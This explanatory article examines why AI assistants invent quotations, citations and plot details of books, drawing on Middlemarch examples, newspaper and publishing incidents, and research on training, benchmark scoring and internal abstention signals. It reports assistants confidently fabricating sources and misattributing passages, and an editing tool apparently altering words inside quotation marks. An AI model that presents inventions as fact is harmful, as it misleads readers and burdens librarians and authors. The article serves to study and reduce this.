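# Preventing AI assistants from inventing quotations, sources and details of books

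## Kinds of invention and the harm they have done

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes answer questions about books with sentences the author never wrote, studies nobody published or events that aren't in the plot. An *invention*, or fabrication, is a quotation, source or detail of a book that an assistant presents as real but that has no basis in any text. It is one form of *hallucination*, the researchers' term for a plausible false statement that an AI model presents as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) distinguishes hallucination from most human misinformation because hallucinations can arise without anyone intending to deceive.

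### How an assistant comes to answer

Every such assistant runs on a *language model*, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model reads and writes in *tokens*, pieces of text that in English average about three quarters of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model produces a quotation in the same way as a recipe or a joke, and no step looks the words up. That is why Maguire tells students in *What is an AI hallucination?*, a guide for a university library, that a false answer is not a sign that the tool is working incorrectly.

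Training leaves a very large set of numbers in the model. *Bad Readers*, a New York Review of Books essay on chatbots and quotations, describes them as a record of statistical relationships between words, kept in place of the words themselves. It borrows the writer Ted Chiang's comparison to a compressed photograph, which takes up less space but has blurrier detail. The comparison fits most of the content of most books, though a famous passage that appears often in the training text can survive word for word. Where detail has been lost, the model can still produce text in the right form, and training tends to reward giving an answer over admitting ignorance.

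An assistant that uses only what it learned in training is *answering from memory*, which researchers call "closed-book". If the model's input includes all or part of the book, the assistant is *answering from the text*, or "open-book". The *context window* is the largest amount of text the model can take in at once, and it has to hold the question, the earlier conversation and the book. A long Victorian novel can run to more than 400,000 tokens, which fits in some context windows but not others. When a book doesn't fit, developers use *retrieval*, in which a program searches a text or database for relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. Web search in a chatbot is retrieval from the internet.

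Retrieval makes answers more accurate, as Shao notes, but hallucinations persist because the model still composes its reply by prediction. The search can also return an unreliable source. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited as fact an April Fools' satire about microscopic bees powering computers.

Most products also have a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These instructions may, for instance, limit the assistant to quoting from supplied text. Users rarely see them, and often cannot tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the supplied text.

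### Three requests about one novel

George Eliot's *Middlemarch* (1871–72) is a convenient book for illustrating all this. The novel follows several connected stories in a fictional town in the English Midlands between 1829 and 1832. The main one is about Dorothea Brooke, an ardent young woman who marries a dry, elderly scholar, Edward Casaubon. The book is long and has many characters, and critics have written about it for a century and a half. It is also out of copyright, and Project Gutenberg, a free online library, has the full text, so anyone can check a quotation in seconds.

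Suppose a reader asks an assistant for three things. The first is the opening of Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Its Prelude begins "Who that cares much to know the history of man", and only the exact words are correct. The second is what happens to John Raffles, a minor character who blackmails the banker Bulstrode. The assistant can say in its own words that Raffles dies in Bulstrode's care at Stone Court, a house Bulstrode owns, but the facts are scattered over many chapters. The third is the name of a critical study. One real example is Patricia Beer's *Reader, I Married Him* (Macmillan, 1974), on the women characters of Jane Austen, Charlotte Brontë, Elizabeth Gaskell and Eliot. Having the full text of the novel in the context window doesn't help with this last request, because the novel doesn't list studies of itself.

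The answers can go wrong in seven ways, and each calls for its own check.

| Error | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | "A good life is a lamp carried for strangers", credited to Dorothea; the sentence is not in the novel | Search the full text for the words |
| Real words, wrong author or character | Dorothea's remark that Sir James Chettam is "a good creature", credited to her sister Celia | Find the words, then confirm the speaker from the lines around them and the author from the title page |
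| Altered wording | "The history of mankind" where the Prelude has "the history of man" | Compare with the original character by character |
| Non-existent work | A study of *Middlemarch* with a plausible title, publisher and year, which nobody wrote | Look up title and author in library catalogues |
| Real work, wrong details | Beer's study with the date 1984 | Compare each detail with the catalogue record |
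| Real work that does not say what is claimed | Beer's study as the source for a claim about Casaubon that is not in it | Open the work and read the passage |
| Invented plot event | Raffles stands trial for blackmail | Read every scene in which Raffles appears |

A check that catches one error will often miss another. A search for the remark that Sir James is "a good creature, and more sensible than any one would imagine" will find it in Eliot's text even if the assistant has credited it to the wrong character. Celia, who is in the same carriage, speaks the line before, so a checker has to read the exchange to tell whose words they are. A search that tolerates small differences will match the misquotation "the history of mankind" to the Prelude. A catalogue can confirm that Beer's study exists, but not what is on its pages.

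Some checks also take more work than others. A program that has the text and a catalogue can do most of the comparison of wording, titles and dates. An invented event is harder to check because there is no fixed string to look for, and a search for the name "Raffles" misses the places where the narrator or another character refers to him in some other way. A person or another program has to read the scenes and judge whether the event happens in them.

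Pastiche and interpretation resemble invention but are legitimate. A reader may ask for a letter that Dorothea might have written to Celia from Rome, in Eliot's manner. The letter misleads nobody as long as it is labelled as pastiche, but if someone later posts a sentence from it as Eliot's, that sentence becomes an invented quotation. Readers also disagree over whether Dorothea's second marriage, to Will Ladislaw, fulfils her or wastes her gifts; Eliot reports in the Finale that many who knew Dorothea thought it a pity. An assistant may argue for either interpretation, but the scenes and sentences it offers as evidence must be in the book.

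### The Powers passage and the summer reading list

In 2024 an essayist for The New York Review of Books posted a passage from Richard Powers's new novel *Playground*, in which a character complains about "an artificial nanny app". A reader replied that ChatGPT had attributed the passage to Dave Eggers's *The Circle*. When the essayist tried the same passage, ChatGPT attributed it to Sierra Greer's *Annie Bot* and added a confident paragraph on how well the lines suited that novel's themes. Google's Gemini gave a third answer, that the source was "likely" *The Expanse* by James S. A. Corey, which is the title of a series and not of any novel in it. All three works are real, but none contains the passage.

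*Playground* had only just appeared, so its text was probably not in the models' training data. In that case, the right answer from memory was that the assistant did not know. A day later ChatGPT came close to that answer, reporting no exact match and suggesting two works on related themes. Within two days, ChatGPT had both invented an attribution for the same passage and sensibly declined to give one, which is a reason to distrust any verdict on an assistant based on a single try.

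Novelty does not explain everything, however. The essayist also asked ChatGPT for the source of a line about planting "avenues of oaks, not a bed of mushrooms". ChatGPT credited the landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted and explained how the thought fitted his work. In fact, John J. Carty, chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, said it. Google Book Search can find the line because it searches the full text of millions of books.

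These errors wasted a few minutes of a few people's time. In May 2025, a similar failure reached newspaper readers in two cities. The *Chicago Sun-Times* and at least one edition of *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published a "Summer reading list for 2025" with fifteen titles. NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* reports that only five of them were real. The list gave Isabel Allende a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*, described as her first climate fiction, and Percival Everett one called *The Rainmakers*, set in an American West where artificial rain is a luxury. Neither book exists, but the entries were believable because both writers are real. The first real book on the list was the eleventh entry, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025).

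Nobody at the *Sun-Times* wrote or approved the list before it was printed. King Features, a unit of Hearst Newspapers, supplied it as licensed content for a special section. The section's cover carried the newspaper's name and, as Axios pointed out, no sign that the material came from outside. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, admitted using AI and told NPR that the newspaper had trusted the content it bought to be accurate. Fortune (2025) reported that King Features fired Buscaglia. Searching a catalogue for each of the fifteen titles would have exposed all ten false ones in perhaps half an hour.

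### What librarians have to deal with

Some readers went looking for those books. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that patrons had been requesting non-existent titles since GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, came out in late 2022. The problem grew worse in the summer of 2025, when patrons began asking for the false titles on the newspaper list.

Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, reports an estimate from the Library of Virginia that ChatGPT generates 15 percent of the reference questions the library receives by email. This is one library's estimate rather than a count, and it includes questions about real material as well as those with invented citations. The library has not said what share contain invented citations.

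The work of ruling out each false request burdens staff more than the number of requests does. Emilia Marcyk of the Michigan State University Libraries explains in a report in the AI Incident Database that a librarian cannot prove that a reference does not exist, only that it is missing from the places where a real one should be. Before ChatGPT, Marcyk could be fairly certain that any citation a patron brought in existed somewhere. Published books are listed in catalogues that many libraries share, but a letter or a ledger may exist in a single copy, and Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". Falls's library plans to ask researchers to say when a source came from AI and to limit the time its staff spend on verification.

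Searching for the exact title is a useful first step in checking a citation. A columnist in Information Today recommended it in March 2026 but warned that it is not foolproof, since invented citations now appear in Google Scholar, Google's index of academic literature. Invented citations existed before chatbots. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* describes a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article", essentially filler text, which a professor at Middlesex University found in at least 400 papers in 2017. Anyone who searched for that title would have found hundreds of papers citing it, which made the article seem real.

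Falls has found that people seem not to believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a large historical archive, has published an *Important notice* that warns of invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. It adds that a missing reference does not mean the organisation is withholding information. Librarians and archivists lose working hours and some of their readers' trust because of an assistant they never used.

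### *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about what AI does to truth, came out in May 2026. A week later The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* identified more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections its reporters had reviewed. They were faulty in different ways:

- The book had the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing a language model to a mirror. Swisher told the newspaper that she "never said that".
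- It attributed two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Barrett replied that they are not in the book and that they are wrong as psychology.
- A quotation from Meredith Broussard was genuine, but it came from a 2023 radio interview and not from *Artificial Unintelligence*, the work Rosenbaum cited.
- Lee McIntyre, a philosopher of science, had said the first part of a quotation about "ideological supremacy" and not, word for word, the second.

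McIntyre did not object to the idea. "One might say that about my work, without the quotation marks," he told the newspaper. The quotation marks turn a fair paraphrase into a false statement about what someone said. Barrett's case is worse because the invented sentences credit a scientist with views she rejects, so a reader who trusted them would be misinformed about both her and the science.

Rosenbaum took responsibility at once and said that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing, as his acknowledgments disclosed. In October he published a fuller account, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026), in which he reports that 26 quotations failed checking in a book with more than 400 citations. He describes using AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and insists that it did not write the book. The manuscript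 went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He recalls that the tools' early errors were easy to spot because they included dead links, false identification numbers or quotations with no source, but later errors read cleanly and were missed. He also believes that the AI "fixed" some existing quotations during editing.

That last point is Rosenbaum's own reconstruction. It would explain McIntyre's half-genuine quotation well, since a tool asked to polish prose could easily have reworded it. It is a less natural explanation for the two sentences credited to Barrett that go against her own views. However these errors arose, a request to improve the style of a passage can change the words inside quotation marks, and the person making the request is probably not thinking about quotations.

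*Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), the page for an interview with him that November, gives a lower figure of about 20 fabricated quotations, which may leave out those that were real but misplaced. According to the page, about 30 people who worked on the book missed them. Editors and proofreaders read for sense, style and consistency, and an invented quotation can be sound in all three. Rosenbaum lost speaking events, paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition. He now advises clicking every link an assistant supplies and confirming that the exact words appear on the page.

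Even a publisher that has a book's full text can fail to check quotations against it. In October 2026, The A.V. Club's *Read This* relayed a bestselling novelist's anonymous complaint to *Wired* that the marketing copy for their novel contained quotations that were not in the book.

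## Why language models invent instead of saying they do not know

In *Middlemarch*, Fred Vincy buys a horse named Diamond, which lames itself before he can sell it. A reader who asks an assistant for the horse's name, without supplying the novel's text, may get "Diamond", an admission that the assistant does not know, or a plausible but wrong name such as "Captain". Researchers have traced such invented answers to how developers train and score language models, and to weak signals inside the models that should stop an answer but often fail to.

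### Training to predict text

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining* that produces a *base model*. In *post-training* they turn it into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the fullest account of how pretraining affects a model's factual accuracy. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

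Their main result is that a base model will make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Real training text contains mistakes, and models repeat some of them, but the proof doesn't depend on those mistakes. With enough examples, a model gets spelling and grammar right because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it cannot work out one that was missing from its training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post on the research, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program, however advanced, can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph.

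In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One replied "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two gave different titles and placed the degree at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong. The titles sound like computer science dissertations because a model can learn the pattern such titles follow.

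The proof turns the writing of statements into a yes-or-no test. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones and wrong ones. Then make up a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are wrong statements picked at random. For each item the question is "is this response valid?" Any language model can serve as the judge, because it gives every statement a probability. Count a "yes" when that probability is higher than one divided by the number of wrong statements, and a "no" otherwise. The share of items that the model gets wrong in this way is its misclassification rate, and it limits how accurate the model's own writing can be:

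error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of wrong statements) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are wrong. The second term is tiny when plausible wrong answers far outnumber valid ones, as they do for the name of a horse. The last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from real frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain.

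The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Wrong statements share half the test equally, so each has a weight of one half divided by their number. The model accepts a statement only if its probability is above a threshold of one divided by that number, so it writes any wrong statement it accepts at least twice as often as the statement appears in the test. Valid statements have half the weight in the test that they have in real text, and the model rejects those that fall below the threshold. A calibrated model gives all the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text, and whatever the few valid ones don't take up goes to wrong ones. A model that misjudges 10 per cent of the test will therefore write wrong statements at least 20 per cent of the time, less the two small corrections.

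Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error. But it would predict text very poorly and have a large δ. Pretraining reduces δ, because a model whose probabilities above the threshold are consistently too high or too low could predict better by rescaling them.

A second theorem deals with facts that have no pattern, such as birthdays. It builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed, in which the share of observations that occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

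The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from that figure. With a billion training examples, 364 possible wrong dates and perfect calibration, the corrections total about one percentage point. With only a million examples they total about twelve, so the rounded figure holds only for very large training sets. In the same idealised setting, one training method has an error rate close to the bound, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

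A novel has both kinds of fact. Every summary of *Middlemarch* and most of the criticism mention Dorothea's marriage to Casaubon, but the name of Fred's horse appears in very little besides the novel itself. Many websites carry the full text, but developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training, so the name may appear in only a few places in the training text. The problem is worse for a recent novel, because a minor detail may appear nowhere outside the book and the book itself may be missing from the training text, as *Playground* probably was.

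Exact wording is harder still. A model can learn Eliot's style and produce long, ironic sentences about provincial opinion without having memorised the ones she wrote. The sentence in the Finale about "unhistoric acts" is so widely quoted that a model may well have memorised it word for word, but most of Mr Brooke's rambling remarks are quoted far less often. Small chances of error also add up over a sentence. If a model picks the right next token 99 per cent of the time, and each pick is independent, it will reproduce a twenty-word sentence without error only about three times in four.

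This explanation fits references to books and articles less well. Authors, publishers and libraries all list a published work, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the fault may lie in how a neural network stores information, which is less reliable than a database of titles. They illustrate the general problem with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Today's models use far more than two words of context, but a similar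 weakness could lead one to misdate Patricia Beer's study even if the right date appeared many times in its training text.

These results rest on simplifying assumptions. The theorem on facts seen once treats each fact as random and unrelated to the others, with only one way to write it, whereas a novelist chooses a name that suits a horse, so a model can sometimes guess it. The theorem also concerns base models, which few readers use. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before its post-training and much less so afterwards, so the bound doesn't carry over to the finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely confirms the link between hallucination, calibration and facts seen once. The theory is a good guide to which details of a book a model may invent, but it doesn't give an assistant's error rate.

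### Scoring that rewards guesses

Post-training can teach a model to decline, and it has reduced hallucination a good deal. Kalai and colleagues blame much of what remains on how developers score models. Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 5 per cent chance of being right about Fred's horse, a guess earns 0.05 points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero. Even a birthday picked at random, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores better on average than a blank. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under this scoring, declining to answer is never the best strategy, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

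Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than an invented answer.

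A test of two OpenAI models shows what such scoring hides. Kalai and colleagues ran o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then repeated the test, adding to each question that only correct answers would receive credit and that the model should make its best guess.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
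| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that counts right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini on the plain questions, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for o4-mini. OpenAI had published slightly different figures for the two models in 2025, with the same pattern.

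GPT-5-mini gave more right answers than o4-mini when it was told to guess. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9, or nearly ten new errors for each new right answer. Guessing like this improves the score on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers, but it is terrible for a librarian who has to look for the books. The model declined almost no questions when told to guess and most of them in the other run, so its willingness to guess depended heavily on a sentence of instructions.

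Human preferences add to the pressure to invent. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to train a second model, whose scores serve as rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer a fluent, confident reply to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can receive a higher reward than an honest "I don't know". *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an explicit admission of ignorance.

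Simple arithmetic shows that guessing scores better than admitting ignorance under this kind of scoring. It is harder to show that the scoring is why finished products still invent things. The *Nature* paper reports that a simple method of reducing errors also lowered the accuracy of four leading models, which would put off a developer who cares about rankings, but it gives no direct evidence that any developer dropped such a method for that reason. Developers can also resist this incentive. OpenAI's published guidelines already rank a wrong answer below no answer, and the company released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than an older model.

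### Signals inside the model

Some models decline some questions, so they must have some internal mechanism for withholding an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that become active when the text involves a particular idea, and traced how each feature strengthens or weakens others.

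The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays. When they ran it like a base model and had it complete a sentence about him, it answered "pickleball". In its role as an assistant, it apologised and responded that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The tracing suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in that role, and that a famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the first group and allow the model to answer "basketball". When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, which in some runs was chess.

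The same mechanism can misfire on references. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku declined. The researchers found that Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features. When they damped those features enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. A familiar name was evidently enough to make the model answer as if it could name one of his papers.

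Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found internal patterns in another model that indicate whether it recognises a person or thing. Adjusting these patterns could make the model refuse questions about things it recognised or invent details about things it didn't. The researchers found the patterns using tools trained on the base model, but the same patterns also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

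Anthropic's account is based on a few questions put to one older model. Some of the experiments also failed. Switching on the features for unknown names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the adjustments that did work were much stronger than the model's normal activity, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism. If the mechanism works the same way for fiction, *Middlemarch* is a risky book to ask about. Its title and author are so familiar that the model could answer a question about the name of Fred's horse whether or not it has stored the name. None of these researchers tested this on a novel.

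Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of question. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about 3,000 invented people, places and things, so the only good reply was to decline. The questions covered fifteen relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the chief executive of a company. A model represents each name as a long list of numbers. For some relations, one fixed and fairly simple calculation (a *linear* map) turns the subject's numbers into something close to the answer's numbers. For other relations, no such calculation works well.

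The better the shortcut fitted a relation, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. For example, the relation between a landmark and its country is highly linear, and one model placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States. Lu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut always produces an answer of the right type, whether or not the model has any information about the subject. They describe the link as a correlation because they did not test whether interfering with the shortcut stopped the inventions. Most of their models were small, but the pattern also appeared in one with 123 billion *parameters*, the numbers set during training.

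With real subjects, the type of mistake varied with how well the shortcut fitted. When it fitted well, wrong answers tended to be real things of the right type, such as Nike as the maker of a camera part, whereas models more often made up names when it fitted badly. The difference is much like that between crediting a real novel to the wrong author and inventing a novel.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans towards answering before it has written a word. A model's probability for each token comes from a score. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as the openings of "Don't know" and "Insufficient evidence", and all the rest. For a question x, the margin is

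Δ(x) = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more, and towards abstaining if it is negative. One small model had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no answer, which made its top answering token about 26 times as probable as its top abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases.

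Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models on three kinds of unanswerable question: those with no definite answer, those with an accompanying passage that didn't contain the answer, and those that needed a document the testers had removed. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of these questions, with a range from 11 to 41 per cent. But when an unanswerable question was paired with an answerable one, the models leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81 per cent of the time. The models therefore contained information about which questions were unanswerable, but still leaned towards answering many of them.

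Nguyen and colleagues looked for where that information gets lost by fitting an adjustable gate to each component of the models and recording which gates affected the margin. Only about 5 per cent of the components had much effect. A model processes its input through a stack of layers, each adding to a running total. The components that push the total towards answering are mostly in the earlier layers. Those that push it towards abstaining come later, and in many cases they are too weak to reverse what has built up by then.

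A moderate boost to the late components cut unsupported answers from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32 to 41.5 per cent. Even a thousandfold boost left some unsupported answers. A small additional program that read each component's contribution separately did better. It cut wrongly declined questions to 12.7 per cent and was right about whether to answer or abstain 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone.

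The ten models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single specialised processor. The leading commercial assistants are probably much larger, though their makers don't publish the figures. Nguyen and colleagues got similar improvements on two models that were still modest in size, at 27 and 35 billion parameters. Their study also leaves out wrong answers to questions that have a right answer, such as what Fred's horse is called.

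Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, included such questions, though with even smaller models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters declined 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training text ended. It declined none of the obscure older questions and got two thirds of them wrong. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong man. Kazei concludes that signs of a recent date triggered the refusals, and a question about a Victorian novel contains no such signs.

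The internal state of that model before its first word also gave some indication of whether it would refuse or invent, beyond what the wording of the question revealed. Kazei could make every reply open like a refusal by pushing the state in one direction, but only about a third ended as refusals. The others went back to supplying an answer. A tester who looks only for apologetic openings will therefore count some inventions as abstentions.

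### Whether invention is unavoidable

Much of the public discussion has reduced this research to the claim that language models will always hallucinate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* attributed that claim to OpenAI. IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university guide, tells students that hallucinations are inevitable and lists the OpenAI preprint in its notes.

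Kalai and colleagues prove in their preprint that a calibrated base model must make errors. But post-training can change the calibration, and an assistant can abstain. In a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", they describe a program that never hallucinates because it has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

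Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) defend a stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a correct answer that some computer program could produce. They prove that no language model can learn every such set of answers, so a model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong. The reasoning resembles a classic argument in mathematics. One can list all possible programs, then define a set of "correct" answers that differs from the first program's answer to one question, the second program's answer to another, and so on.

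Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematical proof that hallucination is inevitable but disagree about what it means in practice. They prove that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but also that those inputs can be vanishingly rare. For example, there are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million words, but nobody asks them. They also prove that with enough good training data and a suitable method, a developer can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. The data condition is hard to meet for minor details of books, because there isn't enough data about a fact that the training text mentions once or never.

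Imamura starts from the standard result that a program forced to answer yes or no to every question in a sufficiently rich mathematical theory must sometimes be wrong. If the program may also abstain, it can avoid all errors, but only by abstaining on some statements that the theory can prove or refute. Imamura stresses that this is a worst case and does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

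In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some of the knowledge. When they compete over the same fact, the model cannot do four things at once: report all that knowledge truthfully, keep its confidence within what the parts support, use every relevant part, and give the best possible answer. Despite the paper's title, he states that this does not prove that every model or every query must fail. He also distinguishes whether an answer is true from whether evidence supports it. No signal inside a model can guarantee truth in the worst case, but a program can sometimes check support if someone supplies the evidence.

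For questions about books, the view that hallucination results from incentives is more accurate than the view that it is inevitable. But better incentives won't be enough by themselves, because the model must also abstain on the right questions. In the small models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a push towards abstaining also made them decline more questions that had answers. An assistant that answers from memory will either invent some details or withhold some that it could have given correctly. Better internal signals can reduce both errors but not eliminate them.

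The proofs by Xu and colleagues and by Imamura matter even less when the text is available, because both depend on there being infinitely many possible questions. *Middlemarch* is finite, so a program can search the whole novel for a given sentence in a fraction of a second.

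## Answering questions about a book from memory

An assistant answering from memory can draw on many pages of exact wording for a few famous books. For many others, it has roughly the information found in summaries, reviews and criticism, and for most books it has very little. Its developer has to decide which questions it should still answer, and in how much detail.

### What a model retains of a book

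Developers train models on far more books than any model can recite, so a model may not have memorised a book it was trained on. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite Alex Reisner's count in *The Atlantic* of about 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, a third of them fiction.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, to measure how much of each of 200 books they had memorized. They drew half the books at random from Books3, a file-shared collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They chose the other half to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

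The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they took a passage of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, gave the model the first half and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half. They counted the second half as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one try in a thousand, which is far higher than chance would produce. For one novel published after the models' training, every probability was more than a trillion times lower than that threshold, apart from those for the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

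The share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one memorised stretch is its *extraction coverage*. In Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorised most, coverage varied enormously:

| Book | Extraction coverage |
|---|---|
| J. K. Rowling, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | about 96% |
| Paulo Coelho, *The Alchemist* | about 49% |
| Toni Morrison, *Beloved* | about 12.5% |
| Richard Kadrey, *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |

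Most of the 200 books had less than 2 per cent coverage. The amount memorised depends on the model as well as the book. Two models of similar size from other companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had memorised only 4 and 6 per cent of *The Alchemist*.

A model can also reproduce a book's famous lines without having memorized the rest of the book. The seven largest models all reproduced the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites quote. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could continue passages from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech quoted in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but none of Coates's own prose. The "unhistoric acts" sentence in *Middlemarch* is probably a similar case.

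These percentages don't measure how likely an assistant is to quote a book correctly. Cooper and colleagues gave the model the true preceding words each time, whereas a reader who asks what Dorothea says about cottages gives it none. They also counted even passages that the model would get right only once in a thousand tries. Counting only those it would get right at least half the time lowers coverage of *Harry Potter* from 96 to 43 per cent. Giving the model more preceding text can raise coverage, which rose to nearly 80 per cent for *Beloved* with 800 tokens instead of 50. The researchers tested models that simply continue a text, not finished assistants.

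Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) had earlier found the same gap between famous and obscure books in the models behind ChatGPT. In *Speak, Memory*, they took short passages from 571 works of fiction, hid the character name in each, and told the model to guess it. The passages contained no other names, so the guess had to come from knowledge of the book. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got every name wrong. GPT-4 got 98 per cent right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 70 per cent for Jane Austen's *Emma*. Its average was 24 per cent for novels published before 1923, 3 per cent for later bestsellers, and about 2 per cent both for novels by Black authors and for English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States.

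Among the older books, GPT-4 tended to score higher on those whose sentences appeared on more web pages, with a correlation of 0.74. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both the scores and the page counts, since a popular book is also more likely to appear several times in the training data. *OWL* (2025), a study of recall across languages, reports a similar contrast between well-known titles such as *Alice* and less prominent works, for which accuracy was close to zero.

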